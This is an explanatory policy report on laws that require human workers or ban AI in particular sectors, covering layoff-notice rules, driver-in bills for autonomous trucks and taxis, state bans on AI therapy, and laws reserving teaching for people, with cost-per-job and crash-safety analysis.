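# Laws that require human workers or ban AI in a sector: what they do and what they cost

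## What the laws require and why they are proposed

Some laws require employers to use people for work that a machine could do, and others ban the machine. Such rules are much older than artificial intelligence, but AI has widened the range of jobs they might cover because software now handles much office and professional work. Legislators and unions have begun to propose human-worker rules for industries that never had them, and unions sometimes write the same terms into contracts. Whether set by law or contract, the rules protect some people's jobs at other people's expense, and most of the argument is about how much each group gains or loses.

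Four kinds of rule are common. A *human-share floor* requires people to do at least a given share of the work in a firm or a whole sector. A law requiring people to answer half of all calls to a bank's helpline would be an example. A *minimum staffing rule* sets a minimum number of people per machine, vehicle, shop or patient, or requires a public pool to have one lifeguard for every so many swimmers. A *human-presence rule* requires a qualified person to be present while the machine works. In many places, a pharmacy may dispense medicine only when a pharmacist is on the premises, even if a robot counts the pills. A law requiring a driver in the cab of a self-driving truck is also a human-presence rule. A *sectoral ban* forbids the use of AI or another machine for particular work in one industry or profession.

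California adopted a limited ban on 30 September 2026. Lawyers there may not fully hand over core legal work, such as drafting briefs or giving legal judgment, to AI, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Because the law bans only full delegation, a lawyer who has AI write a first draft and then revises it presumably complies. This is close to a human-oversight rule, which requires that somebody be able to check, correct or stop an automated system but does not set a number of workers.

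The four kinds of rule protect different numbers of jobs as machines improve. A presence rule protects fewer jobs as each machine does more, because one pharmacist can stand next to a robot that fills two hundred prescriptions a day or one that fills two thousand. A staffing rule tied to swimmers or patients protects the same number of jobs as long as the number of swimmers or patients stays the same. The effect of a floor depends on what the law counts. If people must answer half of a bank's calls, the bank can use software to answer a million more only if it hires people to answer another million. If people must instead receive half of what the bank spends on answering calls, the bank can use nearly as much software as it likes, because cheap software makes up little of that spending. A ban reserves the whole task for people however good the machines get.

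### Laws that leave the number of jobs alone

Several recent American laws that legislators present as protection from AI neither require human workers nor ban AI. Some of them concern layoff notices. Federal law already makes large employers warn the authorities before a plant closing or mass layoff, and some states, including New York in 2025, have added a question about AI to the form. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has required the notice to state whether the layoffs are "related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change", as quoted by the law firm Paul Hastings.

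California's version, Senate Bill 951, is more detailed. The final text, reproduced on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 951*, 2026), covers workplaces with 75 or more people and layoffs of 50 or more within 30 days. The employer must give 60 days' notice, as state law already required. If AI or other automation caused the layoffs "in whole or in substantial part", the notice must now also list how many jobs are being cut for that reason, which tasks the technology will take over and what type of system it is. An employer who complies can then go ahead with the layoffs. An earlier draft would have barred the employer from discharging the affected workers during a 90-day notice period and given them first claim on other openings at the company, but the legislature dropped both provisions.

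Minnesota's proposed House File 4369 comes closest to the line between requiring employers to inform workers and requiring them to keep workers employed. Employers would have to give 90 days' notice before deploying technology that could displace jobs, pay workers their regular wages during that time and offer them retraining, according to the Minnesota House's *Workers could be shielded from AI-related job loss*. Violators could be fined up to $10,000 per employee and lose state contracts. The bill would delay displacement by about three months but not prevent it. The committee that heard the bill took no action on it.

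From 1 July 2027, another California law, Senate Bill 947, bars every employer in the state, public or private and of any size, from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer who relies *primarily* on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision from the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it wrong or misleading, the employer may not act on it. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) adds that the worker must get a notice explaining all this, and that a violation can bring a $500 penalty. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, stressed in a statement printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) that it does not prohibit such systems. It also does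 not stop a manager from deciding, without using software, to replace two hundred clerks with a chatbot.

Even these laws cost employers something. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed both bills over compliance costs and possible penalties. But the cost is paperwork and some managers' time, which is much less than the cost of paying people for work that a machine would do for less.

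### How many jobs employers say AI is taking

The most quoted figures on job cuts attributed to AI come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and counts layoff announcements every month. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 announced job cuts in the United States from January to November 2026, up 160 percent from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. AI's share of all announced cuts rose from under 5 percent to 21 percent.

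Total cuts through November fell 41 percent over the same period, from 1,170,821 a year earlier to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. Much of the fall came from government, which announced about 300,000 cuts in the first eleven months of 2025 and fewer than 24,000 in 2026. Excluding government, the total still fell by more than a fifth. If AI were adding many layoffs to the ordinary ones, the total should have risen, unless ordinary layoffs fell at the same time. The figures are equally consistent with employers giving a new reason for cuts they would have made anyway.

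The count also calls for caution because it relies on the reasons employers give in their announcements, which nobody checks, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). In the same article, Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, said of the idea that AI is replacing workers en masse: "we are not seeing that in the labor data." The count also includes planned cuts, some of which will take years. In November, Procter & Gamble announced a 20 to 30 percent reduction in its product-supply workforce by 2030, which contributed to the largest monthly total for consumer products companies since at least 2012. The monthly figures are also uneven. Employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May alone, more than a quarter of the total through November, according to CME Group (2026).

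Surveys of managers do not match the announcements either. *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a survey in which more than 90 percent of executives said AI had had no impact on employment, and almost as many said it had not affected labour productivity. Giella found that no layoff notice in New York cited AI in the year after the state began asking about it. It would be strange if none of the cuts that companies attributed to AI that year had fallen in New York. Companies have a reason to credit AI when talking to investors, because it sounds better than weak sales. They have no such reason when filling in a state form, and may have a legal reason not to mention AI. The announcements overstate AI's part, the forms understate it, or quite possibly both.

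The count can also be too low, since it omits jobs that firms never advertise because software now does the work. California's SB 951 requires the state's employment department to report on this "technological cessation in hiring" by January 2028. Actual displacement could therefore be higher or lower than 142,393. Taken at face value, that figure is still fewer than one in a thousand American jobs, which makes current displacement a weak argument for drastic rules, so the case for them has to rest on the displacement people expect in the future.

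*AI & Jobs*, a page by the advocacy group TechEquity, cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent a year before. In Minnesota, the House committee heard that 31 percent of the state's jobs, about 813,000, had "high exposure" to generative AI, meaning that it could automate more than half of their tasks. High exposure does not show whether employers will cut those jobs, change them, or hire more people because the work has become cheaper.

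### The reasons for the rules

Supporters give three reasons for requiring human workers, often in one breath, and the reasons need separate tests.

Most speeches for these laws put workers' income and dignity first. People who lose a job to a machine lose pay, and often standing and routine as well. The test is whether workers in protected jobs end up better off than they would have been without the rule, and whether the same money would have helped them more as a wage subsidy or a cheque. A cheque replaces income but not the sense of being useful, which is a reason to keep the job. But workers who know that their job exists only because the law requires it may not feel especially useful in it.

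Supporters also argue from safety and quality, saying that people catch errors the machine makes, so the rule benefits the public as well as the worker. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection collected examples when it considered SB 947. Cameras in one company's delivery vans marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, which cost drivers their bonuses. A journalist got consistently high scores from a hiring tool by reading it an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German. These are good reasons to have a person review a dismissal, but they are weak evidence on whether a person should sit beside a machine that drives or reads scans, because they concern particular scoring tools, some of them years old. The proper test is to do the same work with and without the human and count the mistakes, then repeat the comparison for each new generation of machine, since the answer may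 change. The safety argument also doesn't support any particular number of jobs. If one person watching ten machines catches as many errors as ten people would, safety doesn't justify requiring the other nine.

The remaining reason is to give workers time to adjust. David Gottfried, the sponsor of the Minnesota bill, told HR Dive that a paid transition period would help workers move to another role at the same company or find work elsewhere. This reason holds up if workers who get the extra time find better jobs than similar workers who do not. It can only support a temporary rule, because a permanent staffing requirement does not help workers adjust and may draw young people into an occupation that will vanish if the law changes.

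A law can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a law that requires a second worker on a machine may give that worker a good income but prevent no accidents. Its defenders can then argue that it supports incomes, and they should compare it with other ways of doing so.

### What counts as a cost

The most obvious effect of a human-worker rule is higher prices, because the firm pays a person as well as a machine, or instead of one, and passes some of the expense on to its customers. Output also falls, since some customers buy less at the higher price and the protected workers are not producing something else. If the machine makes fewer mistakes than the person, the rule may also lead to more people being hurt or badly served. If the person is more careful, the rule improves safety or quality. Growth also slows, because a firm that is barred from using a machine has little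 reason to improve it, and small yearly losses of improvement compound. Slower growth could be the largest loss, and it is the hardest to measure because nobody sees the inventions that did not happen.

These items overlap, so adding them up gives too large a sum. In a hypothetical example, the law requires a toll road to have a human collector in every booth, although electronic tolling would cost almost nothing. The road employs 1,000 collectors at $40,000 a year, and drivers pay this $40 million through tolls. They lose another $20 million through booth upkeep and time spent queuing. The $40 million is a loss to drivers but income to the collectors, so it does not make the country as a whole poorer by that amount. How much poorer the country is depends on what the collectors would otherwise be doing.

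A worker's *outside option*, as economists call it, is what the worker would earn or produce if the protected job did not exist. If a collector who earns $40,000 a year could earn $30,000 in a warehouse, the law makes the collector only $10,000 a year better off, and the country loses $30,000 worth of warehouse work. But if the only alternative is unemployment, the collector gains the full $40,000 and the country loses no warehouse work, only the $20 million in booths and queues. The same law looks wasteful in the first case and fairly cheap in the second. Much of the disagreement about AI and human-worker rules comes from different estimates of the outside option. Such a rule will seem expensive to people who expect displaced workers to find decent jobs elsewhere, but not to those who expect AI to take those jobs too.

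The *cost per job kept* is the yearly loss to everyone else divided by the number of jobs the rule preserves. On the toll road, it is $60 million divided by 1,000 jobs, or $60,000 per job. When warehouse work is available, each collector gains $10,000 from the rule, so drivers lose $6 for every $1 collectors gain. When no other work is available, drivers lose $1.50 for every $1 collectors gain.

The cost per job preserved is the law's extra cost divided by the number of jobs that would not exist without it, which can be smaller than the number of jobs it covers. Suppose the law covers 1,000 toll collectors, but the road would have kept 400 of them anyway for drivers who pay in cash. The law then preserved 600 jobs at an extra cost of $36 million, or $60,000 a job. Dividing by all 1,000 collectors is an easy mistake and gives only $36,000. Both the extra cost and the number of jobs preserved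 depend on a guess about how the road would have operated without the law. Researchers can base that guess on the road's past or on a similar road in a neighbouring state with different rules. Otherwise, they have to use a model.

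## Laws that keep a human driver in the vehicle

American legislators have pushed harder for human-presence rules in driving than in any other occupation. They usually propose a "driver-in" bill, which lets a company run a self-driving truck or taxi only with a qualified person on board. Britain adopted a similar rule in the Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of a self-propelled vehicle. In recent years the legislatures of California and Colorado have each passed a driver-in bill for trucks twice, by large majorities, and the governor vetoed it each time.

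### Four bills, four vetoes

California's first bill, AB 316 of 2023, would have required a human safety driver in heavy self-driving trucks for at least five years. The Teamsters, the main union of American truck drivers, sponsored it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV*, 105 legislators voted for the bill, six voted against and nine did not vote. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as unnecessary, saying existing regulation was sufficient, which left the matter to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Many legislators disliked relying on the DMV for reasons unrelated to truckers' jobs, and some probably voted for the bill because of this. San Francisco's fire chief had complained that robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews, and the chair of the Assembly's transportation committee said the DMV "has not done a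 great job of regulating this space."

The 2024 bill, AB 2286, covered vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, whether they were being tested or carrying goods or passengers. It would also have required the DMV to report, by 2030 or five years after testing began, on the technology's effects on safety and transport jobs. In his veto message, reproduced in *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024) by CARB, the state's air regulator, Newsom wrote that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing of heavy autonomous vehicles and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them. So the bill would have taken nothing from truck companies when it took effect. Its purpose was to bind the DMV, which was then drafting rules to allow the trucks. Newsom preferred those rules, which at that stage limited the trucks to roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles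 per hour and excluded passengers and hazardous cargo. He also complained that the bill's backers had rejected several rounds of amendments.

Colorado's first attempt at such a law, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25-1122* (2025), would have required a person with a commercial driver's licence to be in an autonomous commercial vehicle, watch how it drove and intervene if necessary. If the vehicle carried hazardous materials, that person had to sit in the driver's seat. The House passed the bill 55 to 9 and the Senate 27 to 8, according to Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks* (2025). Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on 29 May 2025. In his veto letter, quoted in CDLLife's *Colorado Governor vetoes bill to require a CDL holder* (2025), Polis argued that the bill amounted to a ban on testing and running autonomous commercial vehicles, and that driver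 error is the leading cause of accidents.

In 2026 the sponsors returned with a bill that was easier to defend, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1286*. It covered only vehicles of 26,001 pounds or more, the weight at which American law generally begins to require a commercial licence. It would have expired in September 2031, and the chief of the State Patrol would have had to report on its safety effects ten months earlier. The fine would have started at $1,000 and doubled with each further offence, reaching $512,000 for the tenth, which no trucking company could have treated as a fee for doing business. Implementing the act would have cost the state $14,357 in its first year, because nearly all the expense of such a rule falls on shippers and their customers.

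This version passed 59 to 4 and 27 to 8 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles*, 2026), and Polis vetoed it on 28 May. Both years' majorities were well above the two-thirds needed for an override, but legislators could not hold that vote because both vetoes came after the session had ended.

The Colorado General Assembly first considered a version of the bill that would have gone to the voters on 3 November 2026. A Colorado governor cannot veto a measure that legislators refer to the people. An amendment turned the proposal into an ordinary bill, which Governor Polis could veto.

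According to the Miami Herald's *Gov. Jared Polis' first vetoes of year include social media warrants bill* (2026), the governor's office had offered a compromise that would require a driver only in cases such as oversized vehicles, school buses and hazardous cargo. The sponsors refused. If safety had been their only aim, the offer was a decent one, since it covered the loads where a failure would do most harm. The refusal makes more sense if they also wanted to protect drivers' jobs, most of which involve ordinary freight. The Denver Teamsters backed the bill in 2025 both to stop automation of jobs and to protect the public. Sponsors could reasonably reply that a 40-ton truck carrying ordinary freight is also dangerous enough to require a driver.

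The state's own experts at the State Patrol and the transportation department agreed with the governor. Both agencies testified against the first bill (Colorado General Assembly, 2025) and opposed the second. One of them would have written the 2030 safety report, and so would have evaluated a law it had testified against.

### Alaska and the states where bills died

In the spring of 2026, Alaska's House unanimously passed HB 217, which would require a human driver in autonomous vehicles. Lehman's *Alaska House advances bill regulating autonomous vehicles* reports that the sponsor, Representative Ashley Carrick, said a qualified person could step in after a malfunction and that the rule "helps to preserve jobs in Alaska in this industry." Carrick also argued that a system that works in California might fail in Alaska, where weather and roads can change quickly. This argument is better than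 most because developers could test their systems in those conditions.

The Alaska Legislature's *CS for House Bill No. 217(TRA)* (2026), an early version of the bill, presumed the human operator liable for any crash unless there was "clear and convincing evidence" that the vehicle's hardware or software, or a modification to it, was the cause. Injured people would have recovered damages from the operator before the manufacturer, even though somebody else had programmed the vehicle. A later version, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Alaska HB 217*, went back to the state's ordinary rules for dividing fault and exempted commercial passenger vehicles from the operator requirement. The exemption addressed part of the objection in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to AK House Bill 217*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, that the bill would stop robotaxis as well as trucks.

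The bill stalled in the Senate, and because 2026 was the second year of a two-year legislature, its supporters will have to start again in 2027. Similar bills failed in Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and Texas in 2025 (Jenkins 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). In 2026, an Iowa bill that would have required a driver only for hazardous loads and an Alabama bill against autonomous oversized loads also failed. Those two resemble the narrower rule Polis was willing to sign, so narrowing a bill does not guarantee that it will pass.

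### The lawsuit in California and the bill in Congress

After failing twice with the governor, the California Teamsters sued the DMV over its new rules for self-driving vehicles, announcing the suit on 5 August (Teamsters California, 2026). *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the suit names several state agencies. The union alleges that the DMV did not properly evaluate the economic impact of its rules or give the public enough chance to comment. Because the claim is about procedure, a win would probably require the DMV to redo its analysis, which would delay driverless trucks but not require them to carry a driver.

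The DMV meanwhile began issuing permits. *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) reported in August that Aurora and Kodiak, two developers of self-driving trucks, were among the first companies to get one. Kodiak's permit lets it test with a safety driver on board. For now, California has by regulation roughly what the Teamsters wanted by statute, but the DMV can drop the requirement once a company has passed through the permit stages.

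Newsom and Polis both leave office in January 2027. Both legislatures already have the votes to pass driver-in laws, and the next governors may not veto them as Newsom and Polis did. This adds some urgency to a federal framework proposed by Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, that would override state driver-in laws for commercial vehicles. Jenkins reports that elements of it went into the BUILD America 250 Act, a bipartisan transport funding bill, which the House transportation committee has advanced. Fong argues that a "confusing patchwork" of state rules holds back a business that crosses state lines. A driverless truck going from Texas to California would have to stop at a border and pick up a driver if California required one. But a national rule requiring a driver everywhere would also be uniform, so the argument supports uniformity more than it supports Fong's version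 of it.

### Taxis

In October 2025, Boston city councillors proposed an ordinance that would keep driverless taxis out until the city had studied their effect on ride-share drivers' employment. Even after the study, each car would need a human safety operator able to intervene, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). If the operator is required whatever the study finds, the study can only delay the outcome.

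New York's bill, S9038/A10087, would require a human driver at the wheel of every taxi. "I'm not against the technology," State Senator Luis Sepulveda, one of its sponsors, told Streetsblog's *Bill Watch*, but he did not want it to leave so many people without an income. He was open to job training for displaced drivers as an alternative. Assembly Member Karines Reyes, the other sponsor, also doubted that the cars were safe.

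The bill was a response to Governor Kathy Hochul's state budget plan to let municipalities outside New York City try driverless cabs. Hochul withdrew the plan in mid-February 2026, citing public concern about safety and jobs (Cilento, 2026, *Why New York must pump the brakes on autonomous vehicles*). Cilento, who argues the unions' case, asked whether officials were comfortable putting every one of these drivers "on the unemployment line". The withdrawal gave the sponsors most of what they wanted without a new statute, because the state had not authorized the cabs.

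Unions have had more success blocking bills that favour driverless-vehicle companies than passing laws that require a driver. By May 2026, groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, had blocked such bills in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026). Blocking is easier because a bill needs both chambers and the governor to pass, and one hostile committee can stop it. Where the law does not yet allow driverless cars, inaction has the same effect as a sectoral ban but draws less attention, since nobody has to vote for it or estimate its cost. Passing new rules is no easier for unions in cities. In Minneapolis, the mayor vetoed an ordinance on driverless rideshare cars that the council had passed, as CBS News' *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob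 Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance* (2026) reports.

An operator requirement burdens taxis much more than trucks. A robotaxi with a paid person inside has the same labour cost as an ordinary taxi, plus the cost of sensors and software, so no company would run one except to test it. Some passengers would lose other benefits besides a cheaper fare. The president of the American Council of the Blind of New York told Streetsblog that human drivers sometimes refuse passengers with service dogs, and that a robot would be less likely to decline a ride at the last minute.

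### India's driver requirement

India's Motor Vehicles Act of 1988 requires a vehicle to remain under the "effective control" of its driver. Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026) explain in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* that the Act does not mention levels of automation, but that legal commentators read it as ruling out fully driverless cars. India also has no statute that assigns liability when software drives a vehicle without a human driver.

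Nitin Gadkari, the transport minister, said in 2017 and again in 2023 that India would not allow driverless cars because they would take work from drivers. India in effect has a human-presence rule like those in American bills, one that covers every vehicle regardless of weight and has no expiry date or safety review. The rule costs little today, because driverless cars are expensive and Indian drivers are paid modestly. The cost will rise as the cars get cheaper, but because the rule is a by-product of an old statute, no official has a duty to track the increase.

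### What the driver costs, and how many jobs are at stake

Jenkins reports a University of Illinois estimate, released in July 2026, that driverless trucks could cut transport costs by 35 percent. Pay and benefits for the driver make up roughly two-fifths of the cost of running a long-haul truck in the United States. If the 35 percent refers to that total cost, a company would have to either save almost the whole cost of the driver and spend very little on sensors, software and remote staff, or use the truck for more hours. Federal rules let a driver drive for at most 11 hours before a long rest, so a driverless truck could cover perhaps twice the distance in a day and spread its purchase price over more miles. Savings on that scale are plausible for long motorway trips, but much less so for city deliveries, where the truck is waiting or unloading for much of the day.

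A driver-in rule would forgo nearly all of this saving. The company would still pay the driver, and since Colorado's bill required that person to monitor the road, the truck would presumably have to stop whenever the driver's permitted hours ran out. A truck that covers about 100,000 miles a year at $2 a mile costs $200,000 a year to run. A 35 percent saving would be $70,000, so if the rule preserves one job per truck, that is the annual cost per job kept. On the same assumptions, the driver's pay and benefits are about $80,000. A driver whose next best job paid $50,000 would therefore gain $30,000 from the rule, while everyone else would lose more than twice that. This calculation assumes that the technology already delivers the full saving, which it does not yet do on most routes.

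Estimates of the jobs at stake in California vary widely. Bonk (2026), in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, reports the union's estimate that around 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs. The Carscoops headline *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026) gives half that number for the same lawsuit. California employs roughly 200,000 drivers of heavy trucks, so the lower figure looks like a count of all of them, on the assumption that every one loses their job. The higher figure would have to include other workers, such as van, bus or taxi drivers, which is possible because the DMV's new rules cover light vehicles as well as heavy ones. Like Minnesota's count of exposed jobs, neither number is a forecast. The first California permits are only a few months old, so the number of truck drivers displaced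 in the state so far must be close to zero.

In a letter opposing Colorado's 2026 bill, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (2026) cited a federally funded study which estimated that automating long-haul trucking would raise total US employment by 26,400 to 35,100 jobs a year on average, and raise annual earnings by more than $200 per worker. With about 160 million workers, $200 each comes to some $32 billion a year. But total employment can rise while truck drivers lose their jobs, and an extra $200 for other workers does not help those drivers. On these figures, the people who gain could afford to compensate the drivers who lose, but that does not mean they will.

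The same letter says that the country is short of 78,000 truck drivers and that the gap will double by 2031. The estimate comes from a 2022 report by the trucking companies' trade association, and there is reason to doubt a shortage that persists for years in a market where firms can raise pay. If the estimate were right, the first driverless trucks would do work that no driver was available to do, and a rule requiring a human driver would for a while preserve no jobs and only delay freight.

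### Crash records for cars and for trucks

Supporters of driver-in laws say that a human makes the vehicle safer, and opponents reply that humans cause most crashes. The opponents' evidence is strongest for taxis. A 2025 study by researchers at Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, covered 56.7 million miles that its cars drove with nobody at the wheel. It found 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians, than estimated for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the usual weakness of such comparisons, unreported minor bumps, can't explain a gap this large in serious injuries, which the police nearly always hear about. Safety regulators have also investigated particular failures by Waymo's cars, and a low average injury rate does not excuse a fault that the company could fix.

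Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. The industry association's letter reports more than 145 million autonomous miles on American roads. Americans drive a little over 3 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die, or roughly 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have caused about two deaths over 145 million miles. Even a perfect record over that distance could be luck, since average drivers would have about a one-in-six chance of achieving it.

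Driverless trucks have a much shorter safety record than driverless cars. Cars in cities have driven most of the autonomous miles, and those miles are weak evidence about a vehicle twenty times as heavy at motorway speed. Aurora began driverless daytime runs between Dallas and Houston, 240 miles apart, in May 2025 and added night runs in August 2026. To show with reasonable confidence that driverless trucks kill no more often than average traffic, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death. A hundred trucks, each making three one-way trips between Dallas and Houston every day, would take nine years to drive that far. Crashes with injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them will come sooner, perhaps within a year or two of commercial traffic. Until then, neither side can use crash records to settle whether driverless trucks are safe. Opinion polls, which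 both legislators and lobbyists quote, can't replace that evidence because they measure how people feel about the trucks. In a March 2026 survey by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, 85 percent of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with autonomous trucks.

Even if driverless trucks crash less than human drivers do, it would still be unclear how much safer a person on board makes them. Someone in the cab can clearly help when a tyre bursts, a load shifts or the police wave traffic onto the wrong side of the road. This help matters most with dangerous cargo and in bad weather, which is a reason to take Polis's narrower version and Carrick's point about Alaska seriously. It is much less certain that someone who has watched a truck drive itself perfectly for six hours would take the wheel in time to prevent a crash.

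A human driver may prevent some crashes but can also be killed in one. Around a thousand occupants of large trucks die on American roads each year, and an empty cab would remove that risk. The sponsors in Colorado accepted this argument for one type of vehicle. Their 2026 bill exempted the truck-mounted attenuator, a heavy truck with a crash cushion on the back that protects highway workers by taking the impact when a car runs into the work zone. The 2025 version would have required a licensed driver inside it.

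## Bans on AI in professions and services, and proposals for human quotas

Governors have vetoed most of the bills they received that would require a human driver in autonomous vehicles, but several states have passed laws reserving professional work for people, one of them with no votes against. These laws were easier to pass partly because states already decide who may practise as a therapist or teach at a public college. Legislatures only had to add that the practitioner must be a person. The laws also met little opposition because few employers were trying to replace people in these jobs.

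### Therapy

The best-known of these laws is Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 1 August 2025. Only licensed professionals may provide or advertise therapy to the public under the act, and a company that offers it through a chatbot breaks the law. The act's list of professionals includes psychologists, social workers, addiction counsellors and music therapists but excludes physicians, so its limits on how professionals may use AI do not, as written, bind psychiatrists.

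Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing, keeping notes and finding trends in anonymised data. The client must agree in writing before AI records or transcribes a session. AI may apparently also draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. It may not make therapeutic decisions by itself, detect a client's emotions or hold a therapeutic conversation, which the act defines broadly enough to include "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" in a professional setting. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm.

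The act's purpose clause is about protecting consumers from unqualified providers, and the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) also presents it as patient protection. The act does not mention jobs. Most quality rules, however, let a product onto the market once its maker has shown that it works, as drug companies must. Illinois has no such procedure, so even a chatbot that outperformed every therapist in the state would be banned from providing therapy. The law is therefore a sectoral ban on AI conducting therapy conversations. It does not fix the number of therapists, and a therapist who uses software to write notes has time for more clients.

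The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), in force since 1 July 2025, puts more of the burden on software companies. They may not claim that a system can provide professional mental health care, or offer one "specifically programmed" to do what would count as such care if a person did it. The fine is up to $15,000 per violation. Clinicians, including psychiatrists, may use AI for scheduling, billing and session notes, which they must check for accuracy, but not to care for a patient directly. Clinicians who break this rule are subject to discipline by their licensing board. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists or social workers. The state's education department must write a policy on how school staff may use AI, including a way to examine its accuracy and efficacy. Neither state requires such a test outside schools.

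The phrase "specifically programmed" excludes general chatbots. Many of the state laws do not cover products like ChatGPT, which people use for emotional support though they aren't marketed as therapy, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Some therapy apps have blocked users in states with bans, while others are waiting for the law to become clearer.

*Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, published by the libertarian Reason Foundation, objects that the law could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. There is some evidence that such treatments exist. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of their therapy chatbot, Therabot, in which symptoms among participants with depression fell by about half on average, much more than in a comparison group on a waiting list. The trial does not show that Therabot matches a therapist,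 but for the many people who cannot find or afford one, the waiting list is the realistic comparison. A ban that removes purpose-built apps but leaves general chatbots alone may push these people towards software that nobody has tested as therapy. Supporters can reply that a bad answer to a suicidal person may be fatal and that a chatbot has no licence to lose. That is a good argument for testing and liability, but it does not explain why a chatbot that passed the tests should stay illegal.

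*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. It counts Tennessee even though that state only forbids systems that pose as qualified mental health professionals, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Maine treats AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice. Rhode Island's law resembles the one in Illinois, and *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (Nixon Peabody, 2026) gives its start date as 22 June 2026. Becker's gives January 2027, but that is when a separate Rhode Island law on companion chatbots starts, so Becker's probably confused the two.

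California chose a weaker rule, which requires human oversight. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 903, a psychotherapy bill, but signed AB 1979, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026). AB 1979 requires licensed professionals to remain the decision-makers in clinical practice.

### Teachers and nurses

Legislators who want human teachers openly say that protecting jobs is part of the reason. California began in 2024 with AB 2370, which requires the instructor of record, the person officially responsible for a community college course, to have the qualifications for a faculty post. An April draft, the California Legislature's *AB 2370* (2024), would also have barred AI from replacing faculty in teaching and regular contact with students, allowing it only as a "peripheral tool". The enacted law lacks that ban, but the Office of Assemblymember Sabrina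 Cervantes' *Cervantes Bill to Protect Community College Faculty from Encroachment by Artificial Intelligence* (2024) still said that people rather than AI would teach the students.

A 2025 law extended the requirement to college librarians, counsellors and other staff, and in August 2026 SB 928 did much the same for the California State University. The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Higher Education, *SB 928 (Cervantes)*, 2026) and the Assembly by 74 to 0 (GovBuddy, *SB 928*, 2026). The bill's sponsors, the faculty union and the state labour federation, called it "essential to protect jobs and preserve the human element" in education.

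A law that costs nothing yet is easier to vote for, and *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* (Zinshteyn, 2026) reported two months before SB 928 was signed that there were few examples of the university trying to replace faculty with AI. The university does pay OpenAI $13 million a year for ChatGPT for its students and staff, perhaps as much as a hundred professors cost. If money gets tight, administrators could try to teach more students with fewer people, and the law would do little to stop them because it sets neither a class size nor a minimum number of teaching hours. One qualified person could be the instructor of record for a course of 3,000 students in which software gives the lectures, answers the questions and marks the essays.

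Illinois has a similar law for community colleges, *Public Act 104-0201*. It requires a qualified person to teach each course and bars AI from replacing that person as "the sole source of instruction". This is easy to satisfy, since a course that a person taught for one week in fifteen would comply. State Senator Mike Porfirio, the bill's sponsor, said it would "protect the jobs of our teachers" and secure a legitimate education for students, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Porfirio works to shield students, teachers from artificial intelligence instructors*. The act contains no penalty, and the California committee's summary of SB 928 lists none either, so enforcement would probably fall to faculty unions.

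The first version of California's AB 2148, a law for schools, would have stopped employers from requiring educators to use any educational technology. After objections that this would disrupt attendance systems, grading platforms and special education, legislators cut the bill down to a statement that school employees and contractors must be natural persons. Staff of the California Senate Committee on Education wrote in *AB 2148 (Muratsuchi)* (2026) that it now works mainly as a statement of legislative intent. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 June 2026, according to EdSource's *California law ensures humans, not AI, are teaching K-12 students*.

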